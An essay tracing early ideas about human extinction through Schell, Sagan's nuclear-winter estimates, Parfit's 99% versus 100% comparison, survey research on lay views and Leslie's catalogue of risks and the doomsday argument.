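# Human Extinction Before "Existential Risk": Schell, Sagan, Parfit, Leslie and Rees

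## Schell, 1982: extinction as a separate loss

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The idea that human extinction is a distinct kind of loss is older. The *New Yorker* staff writer Jonathan Schell, the astronomer Carl Sagan, and the philosophers Derek Parfit and John Leslie had all written about it in the previous two decades. The astronomer Martin Rees brought the subject to a wide public in 2003.

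Others had warned about nuclear war before these writers. In the best-known warning, the Russell-Einstein Manifesto of 1955, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other signatories asked whether people would end the human race or renounce war. They feared that a war with many hydrogen bombs might kill everyone, most of them slowly. They did not ask what would be lost through extinction besides the lives of the billions killed.

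### Ozone loss and the chance of extinction

In *The Fate of the Earth*, Schell (1982) began by complaining that warnings about humanity destroying itself left it unclear which catastrophe the speaker had in mind. President Eisenhower had written in 1956 that the human race must accept the end of the era of armaments or die. Henry Kissinger spoke in 1974 of mankind destroying itself, and a Soviet government booklet of 1981 raised the same possibility. Schell separated four catastrophes: the annihilation of the warring nations, the destruction of civilisation, the extinction of humankind, and the death of all life on Earth. Each would presumably call for a different political response, so he wanted some judgement of how likely each was.

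The danger Schell had in mind was ecological. He called it exceedingly unlikely that blast and radiation would kill every person on Earth. In the early 1970s two Columbia physicists, Henry Foley and Malvin Ruderman, began to worry that nuclear explosions would put nitric oxide into the stratosphere and deplete the ozone that shields life on land from ultraviolet light. The National Academy of Sciences studied the question in a 1975 report, on which Schell relied heavily. The Academy estimated that a 10,000-megaton war in the Northern Hemisphere, using about half the explosive power then in the world's arsenals, would reduce ozone by 30 to 70 per cent in the north and by 20 to 40 per cent in the south. With a 70 per cent loss, an unprotected person could suffer incapacitating sunburn in ten minutes. Survivors who left their shelters to grow food would have to go straight back in, and would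 starve.

Ozone loss could also threaten humans by harming other species. Losses much above 50 per cent would burn the corneas of animals, which, unlike people, could not protect their eyes with goggles, and blinded insects would not pollinate plants. In the sea, the organisms most at risk are at the base of the food chain. Experimenters had found that an ozone loss of only 16 per cent would kill one single-celled alga as it dived to escape strong sunlight.

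Schell largely drew the inference from these effects to human extinction himself. He quoted Fred Iklé, a former director of the US arms control agency, who thought severe ozone loss could shatter the ecological structure that keeps people alive, but the Academy's statements were more guarded. Much of Schell's argument therefore rests on what scientists did not know. Nobody had suspected the ozone problem ten years earlier, and scientists cannot experiment on the only Earth there is. This uncertainty is a fair reason for refusing to rule extinction out but a poor guide to its probability, since revisions can go either way. The atmospheric scientist Michael McElroy told Schell that estimates of harm to the ozone had fallen after 1975 and then risen again.

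Schell claimed only that extinction was possible. War might never come; if it came, the two sides might hold weapons back; the global effects might be moderate; and the ecosphere might withstand even extreme ones. He accepted these as substantial reasons for thinking extinction unlikely even in a full-scale war. His account also lacked nuclear winter, the months or years of cold and darkness that smoke from burning cities might cause, which soon dominated the debate. A 2020 review in The New Republic includes nuclear winter in his account of the war's aftermath, but the 1982 text describes a cooling of a degree or two Fahrenheit.

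### Two imagined catastrophes

Schell called the end of the species a "second death", distinct from the deaths of all the people then alive. To distinguish them, he imagined two disasters. In one, a nuclear war kills billions but leaves a few million survivors on a habitable planet, and their descendants may one day restore the population. In the other, a substance escapes into the environment and sterilises everyone but has no other effect, so nobody dies early and the species dies out as the last people grow old.

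The war causes mass death without extinction, while the sterilisation causes extinction without one premature death. Since each can happen without the other, extinction cannot simply be mass death on the largest scale. A war that killed everyone would inflict both losses, and Schell worried that people would be so stunned by the billions of deaths that they would never notice the loss of future generations.

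Schell thought the cancellation of future generations was "in a sense even huger" than the deaths of the living, but his cases establish only that it is a separate loss. The sterilisation case also brings in a further harm, which Schell described some fifty pages later: for the last generation, marriage, politics and learning would lose their point, people would feel their common life grow cold, and some might prefer to end their own lives. A reader who finds the case horrifying may be reacting to those decades of misery rather than to the absence of the people who would have followed. To isolate the second death, one would have to suppose that the last generation lives contentedly. The same complication matters for the psychologists who later put a sterilisation case to ordinary respondents.

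The international-relations scholars van Munster and Sylvest trace Schell's distinction to the political theorist Hannah Arendt in *Nuclear weapons, extinction, and the Anthropocene* (2021). Her account of politics centred on "natality", the human power to begin something new. Totalitarian rule and genocide attack that power in a particular people. Schell extended the idea to the whole species, distinguishing death, which ends a life, from extinction, which prevents future births. He regarded genocide as the nearest thing to a precedent for extinction because it also destroys what one generation would have passed to the next.

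Others had made similar arguments before Schell. As van Munster and Sylvest show, Hans Morgenthau, another reader of Arendt, argued in 1961 that people wrongly treated nuclear death as more of the mass destruction they already knew, when it changed the meaning of their existence. The German philosopher Günther Anders had written about the bomb in terms so close to Schell's that a German magazine accused Schell of plagiarism, though a court cleared him. Unlike Morgenthau's argument, the sterilisation case lets a reader consider the loss of later generations apart from the killing.

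### A loss that happens to nobody

If extinction is a loss, someone ought to suffer it, but Schell admitted that he could not say who. The living will be dead, and the unborn cannot regret a life they never had. Ordinary sympathy doesn't help, because it needs someone to feel for. People can imagine their descendants short of oil or food and sympathize with them, but extinction leaves no descendants.

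Schell gave two answers, which are in tension. One draws on what Arendt, in *The Human Condition* (1958), called the "common world", meaning the institutions, cities, arts and sciences that people enter at birth and leave behind at death, and that join them to earlier and later generations. This world survives any one person's death but would end with extinction, and Schell argued that the prospect of extinction already harms the living by damaging it. People marry, paint, legislate and bury their dead on the assumption that others will come after them, and these activities lose some of their meaning when that assumption is in doubt.

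The evidence for this is thin. Schell conceded that nobody could prove the peril had changed how people live, and some of his examples, such as the public discussion of sex and the artistic "happenings" of recent decades, have more obvious explanations. A deeper difficulty is that this kind of damage depends on people knowing about the danger. A disaster that nobody foresaw would end the species without causing any of it. Extinction must therefore be bad for some reason besides the dread it causes.

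Schell saw at least part of this. He wrote that valuing future people only as an audience for our books and heirs to our projects would repeat the mistake of the philanthropist who values the poor as props for his own goodness. He also answered that the living should want the unborn to exist for their own sakes. He argued that extinction has no victims, because nobody can miss being born in the way that people who inherit nothing can miss the inheritance. Survival does have beneficiaries, because people who are born can be glad of it.

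Schell was somewhat inconsistent on this point. He had called the cancellation of future generations a loss even greater than billions of deaths, but he then wrote that extinction is no loss, since there is no loser. The most natural way to reconcile these claims is to say that a future with people in it can be better than an empty one even though the empty one is worse for nobody. That means rejecting the person-affecting view, which holds that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist. Schell offered no argument against that view. He appealed instead to parental love, which begins before the child exists and sets no conditions. He also did not claim that future lives would contain more happiness than misery. He said that survival brings suffering with it, and that one must let people in for all of life or keep them out altogether.

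He also denied that anyone could put a value on humankind. Usefulness, he argued, presupposes people to whom things are useful, justice presupposes a society, and beauty and truth presuppose minds that can perceive them. Every standard we have takes human existence for granted, so we can't use any of them to measure its worth. If we imagine a god or an alien looking down on the empty Earth and adding up the loss, we are only imagining a survivor. Schell even said that we cannot call the end of the world bad in any simple sense.

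This seems to confuse the person who applies a standard with the thing being judged. A judge must exist in order to judge, but people alive today can prefer a future that contains love and knowledge to one that contains neither, even if no one would be alive in the second to agree with them. The argument still supports a narrower point, that it makes no sense to trade the species for one of the goods that depend on it. Schell compared this to burning down a house to redecorate the living room.

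Schell used that point against the German philosopher Karl Jaspers, who had argued in a 1958 book on the nuclear question that a free life is more than mere life, and that people might therefore stake all life for a life worth living. Schell drew the opposite lesson from Socrates, who chose death over dishonour. Socrates gave up his own life in the service of his city, but humankind cannot make such a sacrifice, because it has no one outside itself to make it for. In practice, one or two governments would be staking everyone else's lives as well as their own, and even if everyone alive agreed, the unborn would have no say.

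This argument is convincing against anyone who would deliberately end the species for the sake of freedom. But Jaspers spoke of risking life as well as sacrificing it, and risking extinction is different from choosing it. A government might accept a very small risk of extinction to resist a very great tyranny. To rule that out, Schell needed to show that even a small risk is intolerable.

### The infinite stake

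He tried to do so in a single passage at the end of the book's first part, and the argument has been its most contested. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. A full-scale nuclear war might cause human extinction. The probability is unknown but above zero.
2. Extinction would defeat every human purpose for ever, with no second chance, so the stake is "humanly speaking, infinite".
3. A fraction of infinity is still infinity.
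4. Morally, then, the possibility of extinction is equivalent to the certainty of it, and we must act as though the use of nuclear weapons would definitely end the species.

Step 1 is hard to dispute. Step 2 is doubtful, because a loss can be permanent without being infinite. Schell himself spoke of billions of years in which human civilisation might continue, which is a finite span. The step from 3 to 4 needs a further premise, that the weight of a risk is its expected loss, the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. Schell's claim that no standard can measure humankind creates another problem, because it leaves the value of humankind undefined, and an undefined quantity cannot be multiplied by a probability.

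Suppose we grant him the infinity anyway. Any positive fraction of it is infinite, so a 1% risk of extinction carries the same expected loss as a 10% risk:

0.01 × ∞ = 0.10 × ∞ = ∞

If the loss were a finite amount L, the figures would be 0.01L and 0.10L, and the larger risk would be ten times as bad. If the loss were infinite, a treaty that cut the danger from 10% to 1% would have achieved nothing. Schell's own proposals would then be pointless. He wanted a freeze on new weapons, favoured halving the superpowers' arsenals, and hoped for talks to reduce the chance of accidental war, all of which make extinction less likely without ruling it out. Taken literally, his arithmetic makes even a completely disarmed world as dangerous as an armed one, because, as he stressed, people would still know how to build the bomb and extinction would remain possible.

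There is good reason not to take Schell's sentence about infinity literally. He introduced it as "a mathematical analogy", and his surrounding claims are more modest. He argued that extinction belongs in a different category from risks that people can survive and learn from, and that its improbability is no excuse for ignoring it. On this reading, "as though for a certainty" means that governments must deal with the danger, not that all dangers are the same size. This keeps the argument from being absurd but weakens its conclusion, since someone can agree that the risk deserves urgent attention and still ask how much to give up to reduce it. Yet Schell relied on the stronger wording near the end of the book, where he repeated that people must treat the possibility as a certainty and used that to argue for abolishing nuclear weapons.

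The political scientist Joseph Nye objected to this step, calling it a "verbal sleight-of-hand" that produced a dubious moral equivalence. Van Munster and Sylvest, who report his objection, reply that Schell refused to make extinction a statistical numbers game and cared more about whether it could happen than about how likely it was. This describes Schell accurately but only partly defends him. Supporters of deterrence, the policy of preventing attack by threatening retaliation, believed that giving it up would make war more likely. The dispute was about which course carried the lower probability of war, and someone who treats every probability above zero as equal cannot make that comparison.

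A different rule would be to always choose the course with the lower chance of extinction and to consider other goods only when the chances are equal. This would keep the priority Schell wanted and still allow comparisons, since a 1% chance of extinction would be better than a 10% chance. But it would also require surrendering any amount of liberty for even the slightest reduction in the risk, which Schell would not accept.

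### Survival as a pretext, and the end of sovereignty

Schell observed that governments already used national security to excuse the abuse of every human right, and he asked what they might permit themselves once they claimed to be defending the survival of the species. If the end justifies the means and the end is human survival, any crime short of extinction becomes allowable. Schell thought the détente of the 1970s had given a glimpse of this. Soviet authorities added "wreckers of detente" to their list of charges against dissidents. President Nixon invited Americans to treat his violations of the Constitution as minor compared with the "structure of peace" he was building with Moscow, and Soviet leaders in turn defended him over Watergate.

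As a safeguard, Schell kept the obligation of the species separate from the obligations of individuals and states. Each generation must ensure that another can follow, but this gives nobody a licence to do wrong. He warned that a movement that broke the rules of decent politics in the name of survival could justify breaking any rule. He considered repression a far smaller danger than extinction because every political system eventually changes. Bostrom's later definition, which also covers the permanent curtailment of humanity's potential, allows for a tyranny that never changes. Schell's warning about breaking rules is one of the best things in the book, but it is hard to reconcile with an infinite stake, which would seem to outweigh any finite number of rights.

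The same tension affects his political remedy. Schell argued that states had always settled their gravest disputes by war, and that war depended on one side collapsing before both were destroyed. Nuclear weapons removed that possibility. Deterrence replaced war with a threat, but the threat was incoherent, because once a first strike had annihilated a country, its leaders would have no sane reason to retaliate, and retaliating might destroy what remained of the ecosphere. Schell thought governments kept the weapons because they wanted to protect national interests as well as prevent war. When President Carter promised in 1980 to defend the Persian Gulf by any means necessary, he was in effect risking human extinction to protect oil supplies.

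Schell argued that abolishing nuclear weapons alone would not be enough, because a state that was losing a conventional war would rebuild them. Conventional arms would therefore have to go too, and a state without arms would no longer be sovereign in the traditional sense. He concluded that nations must give up sovereignty and find a peaceful way to make the decisions they used to make by war. He expressly left it to others to work out what that way might be.

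Critics found this naïve or worse. The Harvard Nuclear Study Group, in an assessment that van Munster and Sylvest quote, held that living with nuclear weapons was the only hope. Even a sympathetic reader may feel that Schell stopped short of the hardest problem. Any authority able to prevent secret rearmament everywhere would need formidable powers of inspection and enforcement, and it could defend any use of them as necessary for human survival. Schell had warned against this abuse himself, but the only check he suggested was the organised will of the public.

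Schell soon changed the order of the steps, putting disarmament before world government. In *The Abolition* (1984) he proposed that states scrap their nuclear weapons, keep their sovereignty, and deter one another by their ability to rebuild. The 1982 book had already suggested that knowledge of how to make the bomb could itself serve as the deterrent. The New Republic describes this plan as a "way station", with international inspection and conventional forces, on the road to a more distant world government. The proposal answers the complaint that disarmament must wait for a political revolution. In a crisis, however, each side might race to rearm for fear that the other had already started.

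The book's influence did not depend on this blueprint. It was a bestseller, energized the campaign for a nuclear freeze, and, according to van Munster and Sylvest, provoked a coordinated response from the Reagan White House. The New Republic counts it and *The Abolition* as two of the few enduring books on nuclear weapons, but finds Schell weak on domestic politics and says he barely discusses the economics of the arms race.

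Recent scholars have been more interested in Schell's ecology. Van Munster and Sylvest argue that their discipline wrongly ignored Schell, who had connected nuclear war with the fragility of the Earth's life-support systems long before climate change became a standard security topic. They also note a tension in his account of extinction. He described the death of countless species, but he sometimes wrote as though extinction concerned only humans, because he drew on Arendt, for whom meaning arises among people. His later work gave other species more weight, and when he died in 2014 he was writing a book on climate change that he had described to his German publisher as a second *Fate of the Earth*.

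## Sagan and Parfit, 1983-1984: how much worse extinction is

Schell denied that anyone could measure the loss of humankind. Less than two years later, Sagan gave a figure for it in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, an article for the journal *Foreign Affairs*, and in 1984 Parfit argued that most people badly misjudge how great the loss would be. Sagan also had a new reason to fear that a nuclear war might kill everyone. He and four colleagues had calculated how the smoke would affect the climate, whereas Schell had relied on damage to the ozone layer.

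### Smoke, darkness and cold

A warhead that explodes just above a city starts fires over a wide area that give off black, oily smoke. If the fires merge into a firestorm, with winds blowing in from all sides to feed a single rising column, some of the soot reaches the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out. Warheads that explode on the ground, as in an attack on missile silos, add fine dust. The soot absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, while the ground below darkens and cools. Warm air above cold air suppresses vertical mixing, so the particles stay aloft longer. The heating also drives winds that can carry them across the equator within weeks. The oceans cool by only a few degrees, but the continents cool fast. Sagan reported that a drop of 12 to 15°C would by itself wipe out wheat and maize production in the United States.

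The calculations appeared in *Science* in December 1983 as *Nuclear winter*, by Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan, whose initials gave the study its usual name, TTAPS. They adapted models of volcanic eruptions and simulated several dozen nuclear wars. In the baseline war, 10,400 explosions released 5,000 megatons, a fifth of it on urban or industrial targets, and average land temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere fell to about −20°C within about a month. A far smaller war, in which 1,000 warheads totalling 100 megatons burned the centres of 100 cities, also brought months of frost. It used less than 1% of the explosive power in the strategic arsenals. The frost was partly due to their assumption that 3.3% of the burned material in the city centres would become smoke, against 1.1% in the baseline.

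Sagan inferred a threshold for climatic catastrophe of very roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads. The superpowers had close to 50,000 nuclear weapons of all kinds, and he wanted them to cut their arsenals below the threshold. Until they did, he argued, a large first strike would be suicidal even if the victim never fired back. The threshold gave the superpowers a reason to disarm partially, which Schell's argument from an infinite stake could not provide.

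The TTAPS model was one-dimensional, so particles moved up and down but did not spread horizontally. Sagan acknowledged this and estimated that winds and oceans might reduce the cooling by about 30%. He left out this correction to provide a margin of safety, but he also left out effects that might keep the soot in the air for longer. On extinction he relied on a group of 40 biologists who had met in April 1983 to assess the results. They thought that eventually nobody might survive in the Northern Hemisphere. About the species as a whole, they wrote only that its extinction "cannot be excluded", without estimating the probability.

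### Five hundred trillion people

Some people had argued that the difference between several hundred million deaths and the death of everyone was only a factor of ten. Sagan answered that this leaves out everyone who would never be born. He assumed a constant population, an average life of about 100 years and a future of ten million years, which he took as typical for a successful species. With a population of about 5 billion, the sum is:

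5 billion × (10,000,000 ÷ 100) = 500 trillion future people

A war that kills 500 million people has a toll one millionth as large, so by this measure extinction is a million times worse.

The total depends mostly on the assumed length of the future. Assuming a lifetime of 70 years instead of 100 would raise the total by less than half, and doubling the population would only double it, but plausible guesses about how long humanity might last differ by many powers of ten.

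| Length of the future | Future people | Multiple of a war that kills 500 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 50 billion | 100 |
| 1 million years | 50 trillion | 100,000 |
| 10 million years (Sagan) | 500 trillion | 1 million |
| 1 billion years | 50,000 trillion | 100 million |

Sagan also assumes that nothing else ends the species during those ten million years. If humanity avoided this war but then faced a 1% chance of extinction in every later century, it would last 100 centuries on average. The expected number of future people would be about 500 billion, a thousandth of Sagan's figure. A higher risk of extinction in later centuries therefore reduces the expected gain from surviving any single danger.

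A finite stake avoids the worst problem with Schell's argument. Cutting the chance of extinction from 10% to 1% now saves an expected 45 trillion lives, whereas with an infinite stake it left the expected loss unchanged. But the stake is still so large that a one-in-a-million chance of extinction counts as much as the certain death of 500 million people. Some readers will take that as a reason to distrust the method. Sagan did not apply it to such small probabilities. He thought it wise to contemplate the worst "especially when its probability is not extremely small", and he offered the calculation only for those who insist on a number. He also named losses that he did not try to count, among them science, culture, the Earth's long record of evolution, and whatever meaning our ancestors' lives draw from what they did for their descendants.

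### How the science stands

Other scientists soon built better models, with winds, snow and ice, and rain that washes out smoke. Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024), in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, count eleven comprehensive studies from the 1980s and early 1990s. Many found milder cooling than TTAPS had, though most still found serious global effects. Research then almost stopped until 2007, when several scientists from the 1980s returned to the subject with modern climate models. One study of a large war between the United States and Russia found much less cooling than in the TTAPS baseline, but it lasted far longer. Temperatures fell by 7 to 8°C for years and were still 4°C below normal after a decade.

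The main dispute now is about how much soot would rise high enough to affect the climate. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, re-examined a hypothetical war between India and Pakistan that other scientists had expected to cool the world by more than 1°C. The team used the same climate model but simulated the fires in detail, and found no nuclear winter. Critics replied that the simulated fire was unlike the mass fires that would burn in a dense city. A group at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, then found more cooling than Los Alamos had, but a faster recovery than the earlier scientists had predicted. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that scientists at the weapons laboratories have long been more sceptical of nuclear winter than those at universities. That is a reason to examine both sides' assumptions closely, but it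 doesn't show whose are right.

Congress asked for an independent review, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The review included no new modelling, and its remit excluded radioactive fallout. It found large uncertainties at every step from the fires to the food supply, and these accumulate. It also noted that many earlier studies had assumed wars with tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than today's stockpiles would allow. Its largest proposed scenario has 2,000 warheads, the top of Sagan's threshold range. According to Ross, scientists largely agree that a great deal of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the whole planet, but disagree about whether the soot would get there. He expects a United Nations panel to report in 2027.

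If a nuclear war did cause extinction, most of the deaths would come from hunger. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, cites estimates by Xia and colleagues that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. Even the larger famine would leave well over a billion people alive. To end the species, a war would have to destroy every group able to sustain itself, including any in Argentina, Australia and South Africa, where Sagan thought farming might continue at first. According to the review, nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

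If we count deaths, a famine that kills 5 billion people is ten times as bad as a war that kills 500 million. Sagan's factor of a million applies only if nobody survives, and we can't infer from estimates of famine deaths how likely that is.

### Peace, 99% and 100%

Parfit (1984) made the comparison in *Reasons and Persons* with hardly any arithmetic. The book's last section compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He supposed that most people would say the difference between peace and the 99% war, but he believed that the difference between the 99% war and the war that kills everyone was "very much greater".

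The number of deaths alone cannot justify this judgement. In a world of 5 billion people, a war that kills 99% of them kills 4.95 billion, and killing the rest adds 50 million. Parfit's case depends on the future that extinction would prevent. He wrote that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and that civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If the whole possible history of civilisation were a day, he argued, everything so far would have taken a fraction of a second.

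Parfit gave two reasons to care about humanity's future. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by total happiness, would agree with the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick that destroying humankind would be by far the greatest conceivable crime, because it would so greatly reduce the possible sum of happiness. Other people see little value in a mere sum of happiness. They care about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world community, and they would mourn the loss of future achievements, which Parfit expected to be the highest.

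Parfit had good reason not to rely on the sum of happiness alone. Earlier in the book he had argued that doing so leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. He wanted a theory that avoided this. The appeal to achievement does, but it gives less weight to how long a civilisation lasts, so one whose best work was behind it would lose much less by ending.

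Parfit's favourite example of work still to be done was ethics without religion, which he thought people had studied systematically only since about 1960. Rosen (2013), in *Non-Religious Ethics?*, doubts that belief in God had held moral reasoning back, and notes that secular people also disagree about life, death and justice. This objection weakens Parfit's example more than his argument, since the sciences and arts could still advance.

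### Recovery and the quality of the future

The comparison assumes that the survivors of the 99% war would rebuild, but these survivors, about 50 million people, would be scattered across a ruined and possibly freezing planet. To see how much depends on that assumption, let V be the number of future lives that peace makes possible, and q the share of them that we can still expect after the 99% war.

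- Going from peace to the 99% war costs 4.95 billion deaths and (1 − q) × V future lives.
- Going from the 99% war to extinction costs 50 million deaths and q × V future lives.

If V is anywhere near Sagan's 500 trillion, the deaths barely affect the comparison, and Parfit is right only if q is more than one half. For killing the last 1% to be nine times as bad as killing the first 99%, q has to be 0.9. If the survivors would probably dwindle away, the popular answer is correct, but the reason is that most of the future is already lost when 99% die, which is not the reason people usually give. Extinction would still be as bad as Parfit thought, but the 99% war would be much worse than he thought.

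His argument also depends on the future being good. Sagan's sum counts only how many people would live, and a billion years of history could contain more misery than happiness. A utilitarian who expected that would have to prefer extinction. Parfit did not forecast future welfare in this passage. He said only that "it is not irrational to have high hopes" for ethics, which is modest support for a claim about the next billion years. It may be enough for someone who thinks that people with more knowledge and time will tend to fix what makes their lives bad, but the historical evidence for that is mixed.

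### People who never exist

Someone can accept that humanity would have a long and happy future and still deny that losing it is bad. On the person-affecting view, which Schell had to reject, a loss must be a loss to somebody. Killing the last 1% is bad for the 50 million people who die, but not for the trillions who would have followed, because they never exist. On this view, the war that kills 99% does 99 times as much harm as killing the rest, so most people are right that the greater difference is between peace and that war.

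Parfit had attacked this view in an earlier chapter with what he called the non-identity problem. Which people are born depends on when their parents conceive. A major policy change affects whom people meet and when they have children, so after enough generations everyone alive owes their existence to it. Suppose a country adopts a risky energy policy, and centuries later this causes a catastrophe that kills thousands. Under a safer policy those people would never have been born. If their lives were worth living, the risky policy was not worse for them, and it need not have been worse for anyone else. Yet it was clearly a bad choice, so an outcome can be worse without being worse for anybody.

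This is a strong reply to the simple person-affecting view, but it doesn't settle the question of extinction. Under either energy policy there will be people in the distant future, and the safe policy is better because whoever lives then will live more safely, but after extinction there will be nobody. A critic can accept everything Parfit says about energy and still hold that we should make any future lives good, but that we have no reason to make sure there are any.

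That neutral position has its own difficulties, including one raised by the philosopher John Broome. A child might have either a fairly good life or a very good one. If adding her to the world never makes it better or worse, then the world without her is exactly as good as the world with her, whichever life she has. The two lives would then be equally good additions, which is plainly false. The critic can instead say that worlds with different numbers of people cannot be ranked. But hardly anyone believes this about a child whose life would be only agony, and the critic has to explain why misery counts against creating someone when happiness does not count in favour.

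Parfit wanted a new theory of beneficence, which he called Theory X, that would explain the non-identity cases without implying the Repugnant Conclusion. He admitted that he had not found it. Leslie, who had commented on a draft of the whole book, later argued that there is a duty to keep bringing good lives into existence.

A person-affecting critic can still regret extinction for reasons beyond the deaths. The living want their children and their work to outlast them, and the ancestors Sagan mentions were real people whose efforts would come to nothing. But these losses do not grow with the number of future people who would never be born, so they cannot make extinction a million times worse than a war that people survive.

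### What people say when asked

Parfit was guessing about what most people believe. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber put his question to 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States. They replaced his nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the death toll from 99% to 80% to make recovery seem more plausible. Most participants ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst, and the researchers asked only these people which difference was greater. Each participant saw one of five versions. The table shows the share who thought the difference between 80% and 100% dying was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying.

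| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Catastrophe sterilises people | 47% | 29% |
| Kills people, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Kills people, but any survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and far better future | 77% | 67% |

Parfit correctly guessed that most people would disagree with him. Even among Oxford students, only 37% agreed with him on the plain version of the question. Among people who regarded reducing existential risk as the most important cause, 86% agreed, though only 28 of them answered that question.

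Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and overlook the long term. The reminder's effect supports this, although telling people to consider humanity's future may also hint at the expected answer. The last version is harder to interpret. In it, humanity is guaranteed both to recover and to have a wonderful future, so we can't tell how much people had doubted each.

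The sterilisation version resembles Schell's imaginary case. It doubled the share of British respondents who agreed with Parfit, but the smaller rise in the United States fell just short of statistical significance. This version still involves immediate harm, because making 80% of the world's people unable to have children would cause enormous grief. The question also did not say how the last generation would live.

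More recently, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* that between 66% and 70% of their American and Chinese samples thought extinction within a century would be bad. Americans ranked reducing the risk sixth out of eight social issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction at 5%, and said it would have to reach 30% for preventing extinction to become society's top priority. In China the figures were 15% and 40%.

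Anyone who accepted Sagan's calculation would set that threshold far lower. Coleman and colleagues gave people 10 to 15 minutes of training in weighing risks by expected loss. The training lowered participants' median estimate of the probability of extinction from 12% to 5%, but did not change how they ranked extinction against other problems.

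## Leslie, 1996: how likely extinction is

Schell thought that nobody knew the chance of extinction, and neither Sagan nor Parfit tried to estimate it. Leslie (1996), a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Canada, made that chance the main question of *The End of the World*. He surveyed every danger he could find and guessed that together they carried about a 5% risk of extinction over the next five centuries. He then argued that this estimate was too low, because of where people alive today fall in the order of all human births.

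### A longer list of dangers

Schell and Sagan had concentrated on nuclear war. Leslie's list of risks was much longer, and the electrical engineer Ronald Bracewell reproduced it in *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), his review for Times Higher Education. The list begins with familiar risks: nuclear, biological and chemical war, ozone loss, the greenhouse effect, pollution and disease. It then turns to natural disasters, such as volcanic eruptions, asteroids, supernovae and an ice age caused by an interstellar cloud. The manmade disasters range from genetic engineering, nanotechnology and computers to an unwillingness to rear children. The natural and manmade groups both end with "something-we-know-not-what".

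Leslie summarised his reasons in *The end is nigh* (1996), an article published a month before the book. On disease, he pointed out that new strains develop in crowded cities and that travellers spread them worldwide. When myxomatosis first reached Australia, it killed all but two in every 1,000 infected rabbits, and he asked whether something like it might soon hit humans. But if a disease that deadly had infected everyone alive in 1996, about 11 million people would have survived. It is therefore doubtful that such a disease would cause extinction, though it would be a catastrophe, as a nuclear famine would.

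Leslie also considered a danger from physics. Space may contain a field that resembles a ball trapped in a hollow on a hillside. A violent enough collision in a future particle accelerator might knock the ball out of the hollow, which means the field would drop to a lower level inside a tiny bubble. The bubble would expand at nearly the speed of light and destroy the galaxy. Leslie accepted that even head-on collisions between cosmic rays had not reached the necessary energy, but some physicists expected accelerators to reach it within two centuries. John Reilly (1998), who reviewed the book in *The Long View*, thought this danger imaginary and complained that Leslie presented his scenarios with little attention to order or plausibility.

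Leslie thought "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves out of control, was two or three centuries away. He saw a nearer danger in ordinary computers. They helped to control nuclear weapons, to a degree that governments kept secret, and they ran information systems that might break down catastrophically. The philosopher Quentin Smith (1998), in *John Leslie, The End Of The World*, records that Leslie cited forecasts that the millennium bug would paralyse whole societies. The bug did little harm in the end. Leslie also reported that people working on artificial intelligence often expected computers to overtake humans in the coming century. Several of them thought it might be good if smarter, happier and longer-lived machines replaced everyone.

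Leslie replied that it was far from clear that computers, however smart, would ever be conscious. If they were not, replacing people with them would leave nobody whose life was worth living, and a philosophical mistake would have helped to end the species. His list puts such "risks from philosophy" under a separate heading, which includes Schopenhauer's pessimism and negative utilitarianism. The latter is the view that only reducing suffering matters, and it seems to recommend painless extinction.

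Leslie's chapter on why we should prolong human history answers these views. He complained that many philosophers treat ethics as a way of reducing conflicts between whatever people happen to exist, and conclude that those who will never exist cannot have a right to be born. According to Reilly, Leslie's particular target was John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* bases justice on fairness. Fairness requires us to treat people equally, but not to ensure that there are any people. This is a good objection to anyone who thinks fairness is the whole of ethics, though Rawls offered only a theory of just institutions. Leslie held that we have a duty to keep the human race in existence, though he joked that the opposing doctrines would endanger our survival only if anyone listened to philosophers.

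Leslie called his 5% a "guesstimate". Bracewell objected that he had declined to combine the separate risks mathematically, on the grounds that the total could not exceed 100%. Independent risks are easy to combine, because the chance of surviving them all is the product of the chances of surviving each. Twenty dangers of 0.25% each give a total risk of 4.9%. But nobody knows the separate figures, and the dangers are not independent, since a war could also cause famine and disease.

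### The doomsday argument

The cosmologist Brandon Carter thought of the doomsday argument in the early 1980s but did not publish it. Leslie heard of it indirectly, published it in 1989 and became its main defender.

Reilly repeats one of the lottery examples Leslie used to explain it. You think there is a 98% chance that a lottery has 1,000 entrants and a 2% chance that it has 10. Your name is then among the first three drawn. The chance of that was 30% with 10 entrants but only 0.3% with 1,000, so you should now think there is a 67% chance that the lottery has 10 entrants.

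Leslie treated our place in history in the same way. Roughly 60 billion humans have been born so far, so a person alive today has a birth rank of about 60 billion. If humanity goes on to colonise the galaxy, we could easily be among the first 0.001% of all humans. If it dies out soon, our position is quite ordinary, because about one in ten of all humans born so far are alive now. Leslie thought we should be reluctant to believe that we are so exceptionally early.

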